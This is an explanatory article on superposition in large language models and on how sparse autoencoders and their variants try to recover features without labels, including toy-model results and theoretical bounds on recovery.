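# Can Unsupervised Decomposition Resolve Superposition in Large Language Models?

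## What is superposition, and what would it mean to resolve it?

Superposition occurs when a neural network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A large language model predicts text by computing long lists of numbers, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a network's internals produce its output) want to know what those numbers represent. If there are more concepts than numbers, each concept cannot have its own number, so researchers cannot identify the concepts by reading the numbers one at a time. Since 2023, they have tried to separate the concepts using methods that do not require a list of them in advance. Whether these methods succeed depends largely on what counts as success.

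### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Most of the theory treats a list of, say, 512 numbers as a point in a 512-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point.

Most current language models are transformers, whose layers communicate through a running sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back. Some layers move information between tokens. Others, called feed-forward or MLP blocks, process each token separately using a hidden layer of units called MLP neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs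 and applies a nonlinear function to it. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about a hundred neurons have written to the stream for every dimension. The stream also has no preferred axes. Rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. In an MLP, by contrast, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat favors representing a concept with a single neuron.

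Neurons in language models often respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

A concept might still have a direction in activation space that runs across many neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, take this view. They use the word feature for whatever the network represents about its input, and admit that they have no fully satisfactory definition of it. If feature *i* is present with strength *xᵢ* and has direction *wᵢ*, the activation *h* is approximately a weighted sum:

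*h* ≈ *x₁w₁* + *x₂w₂* + … + *x_d w_d*

This is the linear representation hypothesis. The features may be complicated functions of the text, but the activation is a linear function of their strengths. One argument for the hypothesis is that a neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out in a single step a feature stored as a direction.

The name "linear representation hypothesis" covers several claims, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three. The first is that word pairs that differ in one concept, such as king and queen or man and woman, differ along a common direction. The second is that a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on labelled activations, can measure the concept. The third is that adding a vector to the activation can change that concept and leave the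 others alone. The paper proves that the first claim, suitably formalised, connects to the other two, and it finds such directions for a variety of concepts in a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters. It also shows that training leaves the coordinates of these representations partly undetermined, so the angle between two directions means little until someone chooses how to measure angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that evidence for one need not support another. The dependence of angles on the choice of coordinates seems to be only a limited problem for superposition, because a change of coordinates can make two overlapping directions perpendicular but cannot fit three mutually perpendicular directions into a plane.

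Some concepts also seem to need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic. It is now doubtful that the circles are continuous. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that moving activations around the weekday circle at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B changed the model's behaviour little near each day and quickly between days. Time of day, the obvious candidate for filling the gaps, moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees along the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. This looks more like seven directions in a shared plane than a single continuous variable, although a method that lists directions separately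 could still miss that the seven belong together.

### Why a polysemantic neuron is not yet superposition

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) uses a two-neuron layer to show that polysemanticity depends on the choice of axes, while superposition concerns the feature directions themselves. The layer represents two features, one on each neuron. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, so anyone who studied the neurons one by one would call them polysemantic. But the two directions are still perpendicular, so neither feature interferes with reading the other, and rotating the axes back restores the original arrangement without loss.

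Some neurons are polysemantic in a way that no rotation would fix. Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition, even allowing only one neuron to fire at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, they consider four equally likely features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise divides its probability equally among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two of the features, the model always divides its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features, even though nothing is in superposition. Because of this result,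 the group stopped looking for an architecture that would prevent polysemanticity and turned to decomposing models after training.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that separates the two phenomena. A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other's (their inner product is not zero) and a single decoder can recover the strength of every feature from the activation to within a chosen tolerance. The rotated pair is not in superposition because its directions do not overlap. Overlapping directions also don't qualify if no such decoder exists. When features outnumber dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable, and the error it causes in the recovered strengths is called interference.

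### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example has two features, A and B, and one number to store them in. Each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the other. The network adds 1 to the number if A is present and subtracts 1 if B is. A ReLU decoder recovers A as the positive part of the number and B as the size of its negative part.

| Present | How often | Stored number | ReLU decoder's reading |
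|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 0 | neither |
| A only | 4.75% | +1 | A |
| B only | 4.75% | −1 | B |
| Both | 0.25% | 0 | neither (wrong) |

The decoder errs only in the last row. To score it, Shi and colleagues use the share of a feature's variance that the decoder accounts for, written *R²*, where 1 is perfect recovery and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. If *p* is the probability that a feature is present, its variance is *p*(1 − *p*) and the decoder's mean squared error is *p*², so

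*R²* = 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*)

which for *p* = 0.05 comes to about 0.95. The rarer the features, the closer the score gets to 1.

A linear decoder does much worse. Its best estimate of A is 0.05 plus half the stored number, which gives 0.55 when only A is present and −0.45 when only B is. This estimate explains exactly 50% of the variance in A. Making the features rarer does not help, because half of the variation in the stored number always comes from the other feature. So a linear probe can score poorly on a feature that a ReLU can recover almost perfectly from the same activation.

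When both features are present, their contributions cancel and leave zero, the same value as when neither is present, so no decoder could tell the two cases apart. If each feature is present 5% of the time, this happens once in 400 inputs, and the total squared error is still ten times smaller than if the network stored A perfectly and always read B as absent (0.005 against 0.05). This advantage would disappear if each feature were present half the time.

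Three features fit into a plane in a similar way, with directions 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is active, its contribution to the other two readings is negative, so the ReLU removes it and recovery is exact. When two features are active at equal strength, each reading is half the true value, and when all three are, they cancel and every reading is zero.

### What the toy models found

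Elhage and colleagues asked whether training would produce these theoretical arrangements. Their networks receive a list of *n* artificial features, compress it into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and are trained to restore the original list using the same weights in reverse, plus a bias and a ReLU. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each also has an importance, which sets how heavily an error on it counts.

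In a network with 20 features and five dimensions, where each feature was 30% less important than the one before, the way the network stored features depended on their sparsity. When every feature was always active, the network gave one dimension each to the five most important features and dropped the rest, which is what a purely linear network does at any sparsity. As the features became rarer, the network began to store extra ones in opposed pairs, as in the example with A and B. The less important features began sharing dimensions first and the most important ones last, until at high sparsity all of them shared. A network with five features and two dimensions shows the same progression. It stored two features when they were dense, four in two opposed pairs when each was absent 80% of the time, and all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

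Two opposing terms in the loss explain this. Representing a feature lowers the loss in proportion to the feature's importance, while interference between overlapping features raises it. In a linear network, the interference always raises the loss at least as much as representing an extra feature lowers it. With a ReLU, interference that pushes an inactive feature below zero adds nothing to the loss as long as only one feature is active, and rare features are seldom active together.

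To isolate how networks allocate a dimension between features, the group trained networks with two features and only one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and also varied how often both features were active, training ten networks at each setting. Depending on the setting, the networks dropped the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or represented both features in the same dimension. The outcome changed abruptly as the settings varied, and an exact calculation for the simplified problem confirmed that the change was discontinuous.

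In a further experiment, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and his co-authors measured the fraction of a dimension each feature occupied. The fractions clustered at 1/2 for opposed pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/4 for tetrahedra. They suspected that some of this geometry was peculiar to their set-up. Another of their experiments suggests that networks can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. Computing an absolute value exactly takes two ReLU neurons per feature, but a network with 40 neurons, trained to compute the absolute values of 100 features, represented more than 40 of them once the features were sparse enough.

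Most of these experiments used features that occur independently, but features in text are often correlated. Elhage's group had already found that networks give correlated features similar directions when there is no room to keep them perpendicular. Prieto and colleagues trained networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text. When the compression was tight, or when training penalised large weights, words that occur together got overlapping directions. This overlap helped the networks reconstruct the records. For example, the presence of "December" contributed to the correct reconstruction of "Christmas". The directions for the months also formed a circle. Overlap in a real model may therefore carry information about which concepts go together, and a method that treats all of it as noise would start from a wrong assumption.

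In all of these cases the experimenters chose the features and could check what the network did with each one. For language models, the evidence of superposition is indirect. A language model has many rare features to represent, so the toy models would lead us to expect polysemantic neurons, and it does have many. But as the rotated pair shows, other causes can also contribute to polysemanticity.

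### Why the method should be unsupervised

Nobody has a complete list of the features that a language model represents. A linear probe can only test for a concept that someone has already thought of and labelled examples for. Elhage and colleagues wanted the whole list for use in safety arguments, because claiming that a model has no mechanism of a certain kind requires being able to go through all of its parts. They defined a "solution to superposition" as any method that enumerates the features or, equivalently, unfolds each activation into that of an imaginary larger network with one neuron per feature. They saw three possible approaches: training models without superposition, finding the feature directions in an ordinary model after training, and combining the two.

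Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) took the second approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They supposed that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large unknown set, and tried to learn that set from activations alone. To do this they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few active units in a wider layer. Based on work with two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, they concluded that a scalable, unsupervised method can "resolve superposition in language models". They hoped this would make models more transparent and easier to steer.

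### Five meanings of "resolve"

Claims to "resolve" superposition can vary widely in strength. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The two weakest both concern whether information about a feature can be extracted from the activation at all, and merging them leaves five meanings of "resolve."

| Meaning | What one would have to show |
|---|---|
| Readout | A decoder of a stated kind recovers the feature's strength from the activation. |
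| Identification | The method finds the feature's own direction, apart from its sign and scale. |
| Replacement | The model behaves the same when the rebuilt activation takes the place of the original. |
| Editing | Changing the feature changes behaviour as predicted, and by the route claimed. |
| Explanation | An account in terms of features predicts what the model will do, inside and out, in cases the account was not fitted to. |

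A method can satisfy one row of the table without satisfying the rows above it. In the rotated pair, the neuron axes and the true feature directions both rebuild every activation perfectly, so replacement can succeed even when identification fails. Readout can also succeed without identification. Park and colleagues give the example of a probe for French trained on text in which French passages are disproportionately about men. The probe may pick up maleness along with the language and still score well on similar text. Even when a direction is correctly identified, an edit is needed to find out whether any later layer uses it. An edit that works shows that the direction has influence, but does not explain how the model arrives at its answers.

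Cunningham and colleagues aimed for a dictionary with an entry close to every feature of the network, which is identification. The steerability they hoped for would require editing to work, and transparency would require explanation if it means knowing why a model gave an answer. Identification in their sense also has to be complete. A dictionary could match a thousand features exactly and still omit the one that a safety argument depends on, and without an independent count of the features, it is hard to know how many are missing.

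## How does a sparse autoencoder find features without labels?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without a list of a model's features or a count of them. Instead of labels, it relies on the assumption that only a few features are active on any one token. If so, a set of directions that can rebuild many activations, each from only a few of those directions, should lie close to the model's own feature directions. Finding such a set is the older problem of sparse dictionary learning, which researchers had already used to study neurons in the visual cortex. To apply it to a language model, researchers choose a layer, collect activations there, train the autoencoder to rebuild them from few latents, and then work out what each latent responds to.

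### Collecting the activations

An SAE normally covers a single site in the model. Cunningham and colleagues mostly used the residual stream, while Bricken and colleagues used the MLP neurons of a one-layer model. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4. They expected a layer near the end to hold many features, but wanted to avoid the very last layers because those specialise in predicting the next token.

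The researchers then run ordinary, unlabeled text through the model and save the activations. Bricken's group ran 40 million passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and kept the activations of 250 tokens from each. They shuffled these so that each training batch mixed many contexts, and trained on about 8 billion activations without repeating any. They judged, subjectively, that more data made the latents "sharper". Cunningham's group used between 5 and 50 million activations and could finish a training run in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

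### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let *x* be an activation of *n* numbers, and let the SAE have *m* latents, where *m* is usually several times larger than *n*. The SAE computes

*f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *c*) + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts the bias *c*, which stands for a typical activation, and then computes a value for each latent. To do this, it takes a weighted sum using the latent's row of the matrix *E*, adds the latent's own bias from *b*, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. The list *f* holds the resulting *m* values. The second line is the decoder. Each column of *D* is a direction in activation space, and the columns together form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by the value of its latent, sums the results, and adds *c* back to produce the rebuilt activation, *x̂*.

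Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to make the following loss small on average:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f_m*)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent values, and λ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. Without the penalty, a wide SAE could copy its input. For a 512-dimensional activation, 1,024 latents could store the positive and negative parts of each coordinate, and the reconstruction would be perfect but uninformative. Ideally the penalty would count the active latents, but a count changes in jumps, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The L1 penalty is used instead because it has a slope. It also requires the columns of *D* to keep a fixed length of 1, since otherwise training could halve every latent and double every direction, which would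 cut the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses a one-layer encoder, a linear decoder and a two-part loss. Researchers initially disagreed about whether the encoder and decoder should share weights. Cunningham's group used one matrix for both, reasoning that the direction that detects a feature should be nearly the same as the direction that defines it. Bricken's group let the two differ and found that when several latents had similar decoder directions, their encoder directions were less similar, which helped to distinguish them. Neel Nanda, who replicated that study on another one-layer model, measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions (1 would mean identical) and concluded that they serve different purposes.

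### A worked example in the plane

In the example of three features in a plane, the directions *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ lie 120 degrees apart. Each has length 1, so the inner product of any two is −½. Suppose that training has already found these directions, the encoder and decoder share them, and all biases are zero.

| Active features | Encoder's sums | Latents after the ReLU | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
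|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 | *w*₁ | 0 |
| First and second | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | ½*w*₁ + ½*w*₂ | ¼ |

As in the toy models, the encoder recovers a feature exactly when it is active alone, but recovers two features at half strength when they are active together. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct the pair, but a feature active alone would then be recovered at twice its strength. No choice of weights and biases lets a ReLU encoder exactly recover both every feature alone and every pair.

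A slower method could do better by searching through the combinations of latents, since only one combination of at most two rebuilds the second activation exactly. Bricken's group tried several classic methods of this kind but chose the autoencoder, partly because it scales to billions of activations. The group also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot access, since the model's next layer, like the encoder, can use only weighted sums and a simple nonlinearity.

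The example also shows how the penalty selects the right directions. Suppose the dictionary held the three opposite directions, −*w*₁, −*w*₂ and −*w*₃. Because the original three add up to zero, *w*₁ is the sum of −*w*₂ and −*w*₃, and the same holds for the other two. When features appear one at a time, the wrong dictionary could therefore also reconstruct each one without error, so reconstruction alone cannot separate the two dictionaries. The sparsity penalty can separate them, because the wrong dictionary would need two latents at strength 1 where the right one needs one, which doubles its penalty.

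### Describing what a latent responds to

Training produces numbered latents without names. To name thousands of them, both groups adapted a method that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had developed for neurons. One language model writes a description, and a model then tests the description by using it to predict activations.

Cunningham's group recorded each latent's value on every token of 50,000 short text fragments and rescaled the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10. For each latent, they took the 20 fragments with the highest values, showed GPT-4 five of them with the values attached, and asked it to suggest when the latent is active. GPT-3.5 then received this description and ten new fragments, five from the top 20 and five random, and predicted the value on each token. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values, so 1 is a perfect prediction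 and 0 is no better than chance. Among the first five latents in one dictionary, one that GPT-4 described as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, and another, described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11.

A description's score depends a good deal on which text fragments are used to test it. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description saying it responds to every "stop" would score well on fragments chosen for their high values, because they contain few counterexamples. Bricken's group therefore drew examples from the latent's whole range of values, and added cases where the tokens it responds to most strongly appear in other contexts. Claude 2 wrote each description from 49 examples, then used it in a fresh conversation to predict values on 60 others. The group also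 tested descriptions against the latent's effect on the output. Claude predicted which of 100 tokens the latent would make more likely, half of which it does promote and half of which were random.

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the correlation with a score based on two rates. A model judges each description against four passages where the latent is active and four where it is not. If *r*₊ is the share of active passages that fit the description and *r*₋ is the share of inactive passages that don't, the score is 2*r*₊*r*₋/(*r*₊ + *r*₋). A description so broad that it fits every passage has *r*₋ = 0 and scores zero.

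### The two studies of 2023

Cunningham and colleagues compared their dictionaries with the residual stream's own coordinates and with random directions. They also compared them with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and independent component analysis, which finds directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible. The main comparison used 150 directions from each method and an SAE with twice as many latents as the stream has dimensions. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the SAE's latents scored far higher than any alternative. By layer 4 they scored about the same as independent component analysis, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. The group thought later features might be harder to describe from the input text alone, since many are best explained by their effect on the output.

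They also tested whether the latents affect the model's predictions, using sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store, Alice gives someone a snack, and Pythia-410M must supply the name. They ran the model on a variant with a different name, then copied latent values from that run into the original one, a few latents at a time. This moved the model's prediction towards the variant's with fewer and smaller edits than copying principal components did. But the autoencoder's reconstructions lost a lot of information. Replacing the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with reconstructed ones raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 25 to 40. In MLP layers, many latents never became active. With twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to describe, so the dictionary could have fewer usable latents than the layer has neurons.

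Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, examined a much simpler model more closely. It was a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on it and focused on one with 4,096. One of its latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in the data, but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active and 98% of those on which its value is high. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone who inspected only neurons would have missed the Arabic feature. When the group removed the latent's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. The SAE's training doesn't use the model's output, so this effect is independent evidence that the model uses the latent's direction.

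To see whether the typical latent was as clear as this one, an author rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored each out of 14, based on his confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the inputs and the effects on the output. He rated each one separately at different strengths of activity, because many neurons seem to respond to one thing when judged only by their strongest examples. The median latent scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis. Claude's judgements about output tokens were right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

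The comparison with neurons is convincing, though it relies on one rater, and the group had first excluded 460 of the 4,096 latents because they were never or almost never active. The group also trained an SAE on a version of the transformer whose weights had been shuffled to destroy what it had learned, and this second comparison gave mixed results. The real model's latents did better with the human rater and on the output test, but the shuffled model's latents had a higher median score for predicting activations, because many of them responded to a single token and were trivial to describe. Replacing the MLP layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text, and 94.5% with the largest dictionary.

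### Shrinkage, and the Gated SAE

The L1 penalty has the side effect of making latents' values too small, which researchers call shrinkage. In the plane example, suppose only the first feature is active, with strength 1, and its latent has value *f*. The loss is (1 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is smallest at *f* = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the latent's value is ½, although a value of 1 would match the feature's true strength without using more latents. Shrinkage occurs because the penalty grows with the size of a latent's value, while the aim was to limit how many latents are active.

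Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, split the encoder in two. One part, the gate, outputs 1 or 0 for each latent to turn it on or off. The other part estimates the latent's value, and the SAE multiplies the two outputs. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. Since a switch between 0 and 1 has no slope to train on, the penalty uses the positive part of the weighted sum that sets the gate. An extra loss term penalises errors in reconstructing the activation from these positive parts alone, so that the gate learns to turn on useful latents.

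On models of up to 7 billion parameters, the Gated SAE removed the shrinkage and needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. Each training step takes up to 50% more computation, so the group gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. According to Shi and colleagues, most of the gain came from better directions rather than corrected values, which means that the L1 penalty had also been distorting the dictionary. In a small blinded study, people found latents from the two kinds of SAE about equally interpretable.

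### Dead latents, and TopK

Another way to avoid shrinkage is to drop the penalty. The TopK encoder of Gao and colleagues computes the weighted sums, keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero:

*f* = TopK(*E*(*x* − *c*))

The loss is then just the reconstruction error. The researcher also sets the number of active latents directly, whereas the L1 design requires trying values of λ until one gives the desired number.

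Keeping only the most active latents makes dead latents a pressing problem, though they also occur in the L1 design. A latent that is never active doesn't affect the reconstruction, so training doesn't change it and it stays inactive. At four points in training, Bricken's group found the latents that had been inactive for 12,500 steps and reset each one to point toward an activation that the SAE was reconstructing badly. The problem is worse in larger dictionaries. Gao's group found that without countermeasures up to 90% of latents were dead, meaning they had not been active in 10 million tokens.

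"Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" describes two ways to reduce the number of dead latents, which no longer activate. The first is to start the encoder as a copy of the decoder, so that each latent initially detects the direction it writes. The second is an auxiliary loss that trains a group of dead latents, usually 512, to reconstruct the part of each activation that the SAE missed. This gives the dead latents a training signal and directs them to what the dictionary does not yet cover. With both measures, only 7% of latents were dead in a 16-million-latent SAE trained on GPT-4 activations.

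TopK gave better reconstructions than the ReLU design at the same number of active latents, but Gao's group warn against treating reconstruction at a given sparsity as the goal. An infinitely wide SAE with *k* = 1 could assign a separate latent to every possible activation, which would make it perfectly accurate and as sparse as possible without finding any structure.

### Letting the number of active latents vary

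A fixed *k* allows the same number of active latents for every token, however complicated the token is. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) instead uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold θ. A sum above θ passes through unchanged, and any other sum becomes zero. Suppose interference produces sums of 0.2 when a feature is absent, and the sum is 1 when it is present. An ordinary ReLU lets the false 0.2 through. Lowering the latent's bias by 0.2 removes it but also reduces the true 1 to 0.8. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.2 removes the 0.2 and leaves the 1 unchanged.

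JumpReLU penalises the actual number of active latents, which the L1 penalty only approximated. For a single activation, moving a threshold slightly has no effect on the loss unless a sum crosses it, so there is again no slope. But the average loss over many activations does change smoothly. A slightly higher threshold switches off the latents whose sums were just above it, which lowers the penalty by λ for each one but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Training estimates the net effect from the sums that fall in a narrow window around the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU rebuilt activations more accurately than the Gated SAE at every level of sparsity, and at least as accurately as TopK. It produced somewhat more latents that are active on over a tenth of all tokens, which tend to be hard to interpret. These made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000 latents.

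With JumpReLU, as with L1, the researcher has to search for the λ that yields a given number of active latents. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, kept TopK's direct control over this number but applied it to a whole batch. For a batch of *n* activations, the SAE keeps the *n* × *k* largest latent values, wherever they occur. Some tokens then used a single latent and others more than 80. The start-of-text marker, which carries little information, used very few. BatchTopK rebuilt activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, it also rebuilt them better than JumpReLU at every setting, but its reconstructions did less damage to the model's predictions than JumpReLU's only at the sparsest setting.

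After training, the SAE must stop selecting latents across a batch, because otherwise a token's latents would depend on which other texts were processed with it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. The SAE instead applies one fixed threshold to all latents, which the researchers estimate from the smallest values kept during training. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which adds latents that operate on different timescales, takes the same approach.

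### Changing what the SAE has to rebuild

These designs all make reconstruction more efficient, but some faults have other causes. One is absorption, where a latent for a specific case activates in place of a more general one that should also be active. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports that it persists in a toy BatchTopK SAE with no L1 penalty, because activating one specific latent is sparser than activating two. The Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, changes the training task to counter this. The first group of latents must reconstruct the activation as well as it can alone, then a larger group that contains the first must do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. When the first group is used alone, no later, more specific latents can fill gaps left by its general ones. Shi and colleagues report that on Gemma 2 2B this reduced a measure of absorption from 0.49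 to 0.05 at equal sparsity, but lowered explained variance by two percentage points.

Another weakness of squared error is that it gives most weight to directions along which activations vary a lot, whether or not they affect what the model does. End-to-end training instead puts the rebuilt activation back into the model and minimises the change in the model's output probabilities. Shi's survey describes a case in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents around one high-variance direction that had almost no effect on the output after the first token. An end-to-end version that also had to match activations in later layers used two. At equal sparsity, end-to-end SAEs increased the model's loss by less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. But when the output was the only target, different random starts gave different latents, and the model could reach the same output through different computations.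 The method may therefore preserve behaviour while misdescribing how the model produces it. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the reconstruction term and adds one that preserves what other decoders could read from the activation, weighted by the tasks that the researcher cares about.

Two other changes from 2026 mostly alter the SAE's data rather than the SAE itself. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) replaces 30% of the input tokens with "..." before the model reads the text. This breaks up words that usually occur together, which lead an SAE to merge a general feature into a specific one. On Gemma 2 2B, adding masking to the Matryoshka design raised a score on which higher means less absorption from 90.8 to 94.6 with 20 active latents per token, but lowered it slightly with 80 or 160.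 On the smaller Pythia-160M, masking raised the score at all four levels tested from 20 to 160 active latents, with smaller gains as more latents were active.

Wang and colleagues question whether a single token is the right unit, because an SAE that has to rebuild every token uses many of its latents for spelling and formatting. They averaged the activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, then trained one SAE to rebuild the average and another to predict the average of the neighbouring passage from the same document. On Qwen3.5-9B, 34.8% of a random sample of latents from the first SAE stood for a stable concept that no surface pattern could explain, against 17.2% for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE with the same text and dictionary size. After the researchers removed telltale words such as "wait", the first SAE also detected 66% of the passages in which a model backtracks in its reasoning,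 while the token-level SAEs detected under 5%. The second SAE was better at matching passages from the same document that share few words. Because each set of latent values describes a whole passage, neither SAE can show what the model represented at a particular word.

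## Can the features be recovered in principle?

If an activation of 4,096 numbers stores a million features, ordinary algebra cannot recover their strengths, because there are far more unknowns than equations. Recovery needs an added assumption, chiefly that few features are active at once. When the feature directions are known, signal-processing theory from the 2000s shows how to solve much of the problem under this assumption. An SAE also has to find the directions, and the guarantees for that are much weaker.

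### Reading strengths when the directions are known

Suppose a model has *d* features, at most *k* of which are active on any token, and its activation *h* is a vector of *n* numbers. If *z* lists the strength of each feature and the columns of the matrix *W* are the feature directions, then *h* = *Wz*.

If no 2*k* feature directions are linearly dependent, an activation made from *k* features or fewer has only one such explanation. Two different explanations would differ by a combination of at most 2*k* directions that adds up to zero. The condition is spark(*W*) > 2*k*, where the spark is the smallest number of linearly dependent columns of *W*. Three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane have a spark of 3, since any two are independent but all three add up to zero. An activation there is unambiguous if only one feature can be active, but not if two can, because *w*₁ + *w*₂ equals −*w*₃.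 A rule against negative strengths would exclude the second explanation.

Knowing that a unique explanation exists does not help to find it, and nobody could try every set of 100 features out of a million. Compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, has a practical method called basis pursuit. Among all lists that reproduce the activation exactly, it picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum:

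*ẑ* = argmin ‖*z*‖₁ subject to *Wz* = *h*

This recovers the true strengths if *W* roughly preserves the length of every sparse list. Formally, for a small enough δ and every *z* with at most 2*k* nonzero entries,

(1 − δ)‖*z*‖² ≤ ‖*Wz*‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖*z*‖²

Random directions almost always satisfy this condition once *n* is of order *k* log(*d*/*k*), so the required width grows in proportion to the number of active features but only logarithmically with the number stored.

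Basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for every activation, whereas a linear probe uses the same weights every time. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves bounds on the width needed for one fixed linear map to read every feature with an error below ε, for every combination of *k* features with strengths between −1 and 1. The width must be at least order *k*² log(*d*/*k*)/log *k*, and order *k*² log *d* is enough.

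The square comes from the worst case, in which all the errors have the same sign. A reading of one feature picks up every other active feature in proportion to their overlap, so each overlap must be below ε/*k*. Random directions in *n* dimensions overlap by about 1/√*n*, so *n* has to be around *k*²/ε², times a logarithmic factor because there are so many pairs. The lower bound is harder to prove, because the map may read a feature along a different direction from the one that stores it. Garg and colleagues first show that any large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes. A theorem about graphs then implies that, if the layer is too narrow, some feature gets interference from 2*k* others, at least *k* of which push its reading the same way.

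For a million features with 100 active, natural logarithms and all constants omitted, the bounds come to the following.

| How the strengths are read | Combinations covered | Order of width | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation for each activation | All | *k* log(*d*/*k*) is enough | 920 |
| One fixed linear map | All | *k*² log(*d*/*k*)/log *k* is necessary | 20,000 |
| One fixed linear map | All | *k*² log *d* is enough | 138,000 |
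| One fixed linear map, random directions | Nearly all | *k* log *d* is enough | 1,400 |

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, work through the same example and point out that a typical transformer's width of 4,096 is well above 920 and far below 20,000. The example is too rough to show that language models hold features that only an optimiser could read. The omitted constants could change any of these figures severalfold, and nobody knows how many features are active in a real model. The lower bound also applies only when ε exceeds √5 *k*^1.5/√*d*, which is 2.24 here, more than the largest possible strength. With 100 active features, the theorem would cover an error below ½ only if there were more than 20 million features in all.

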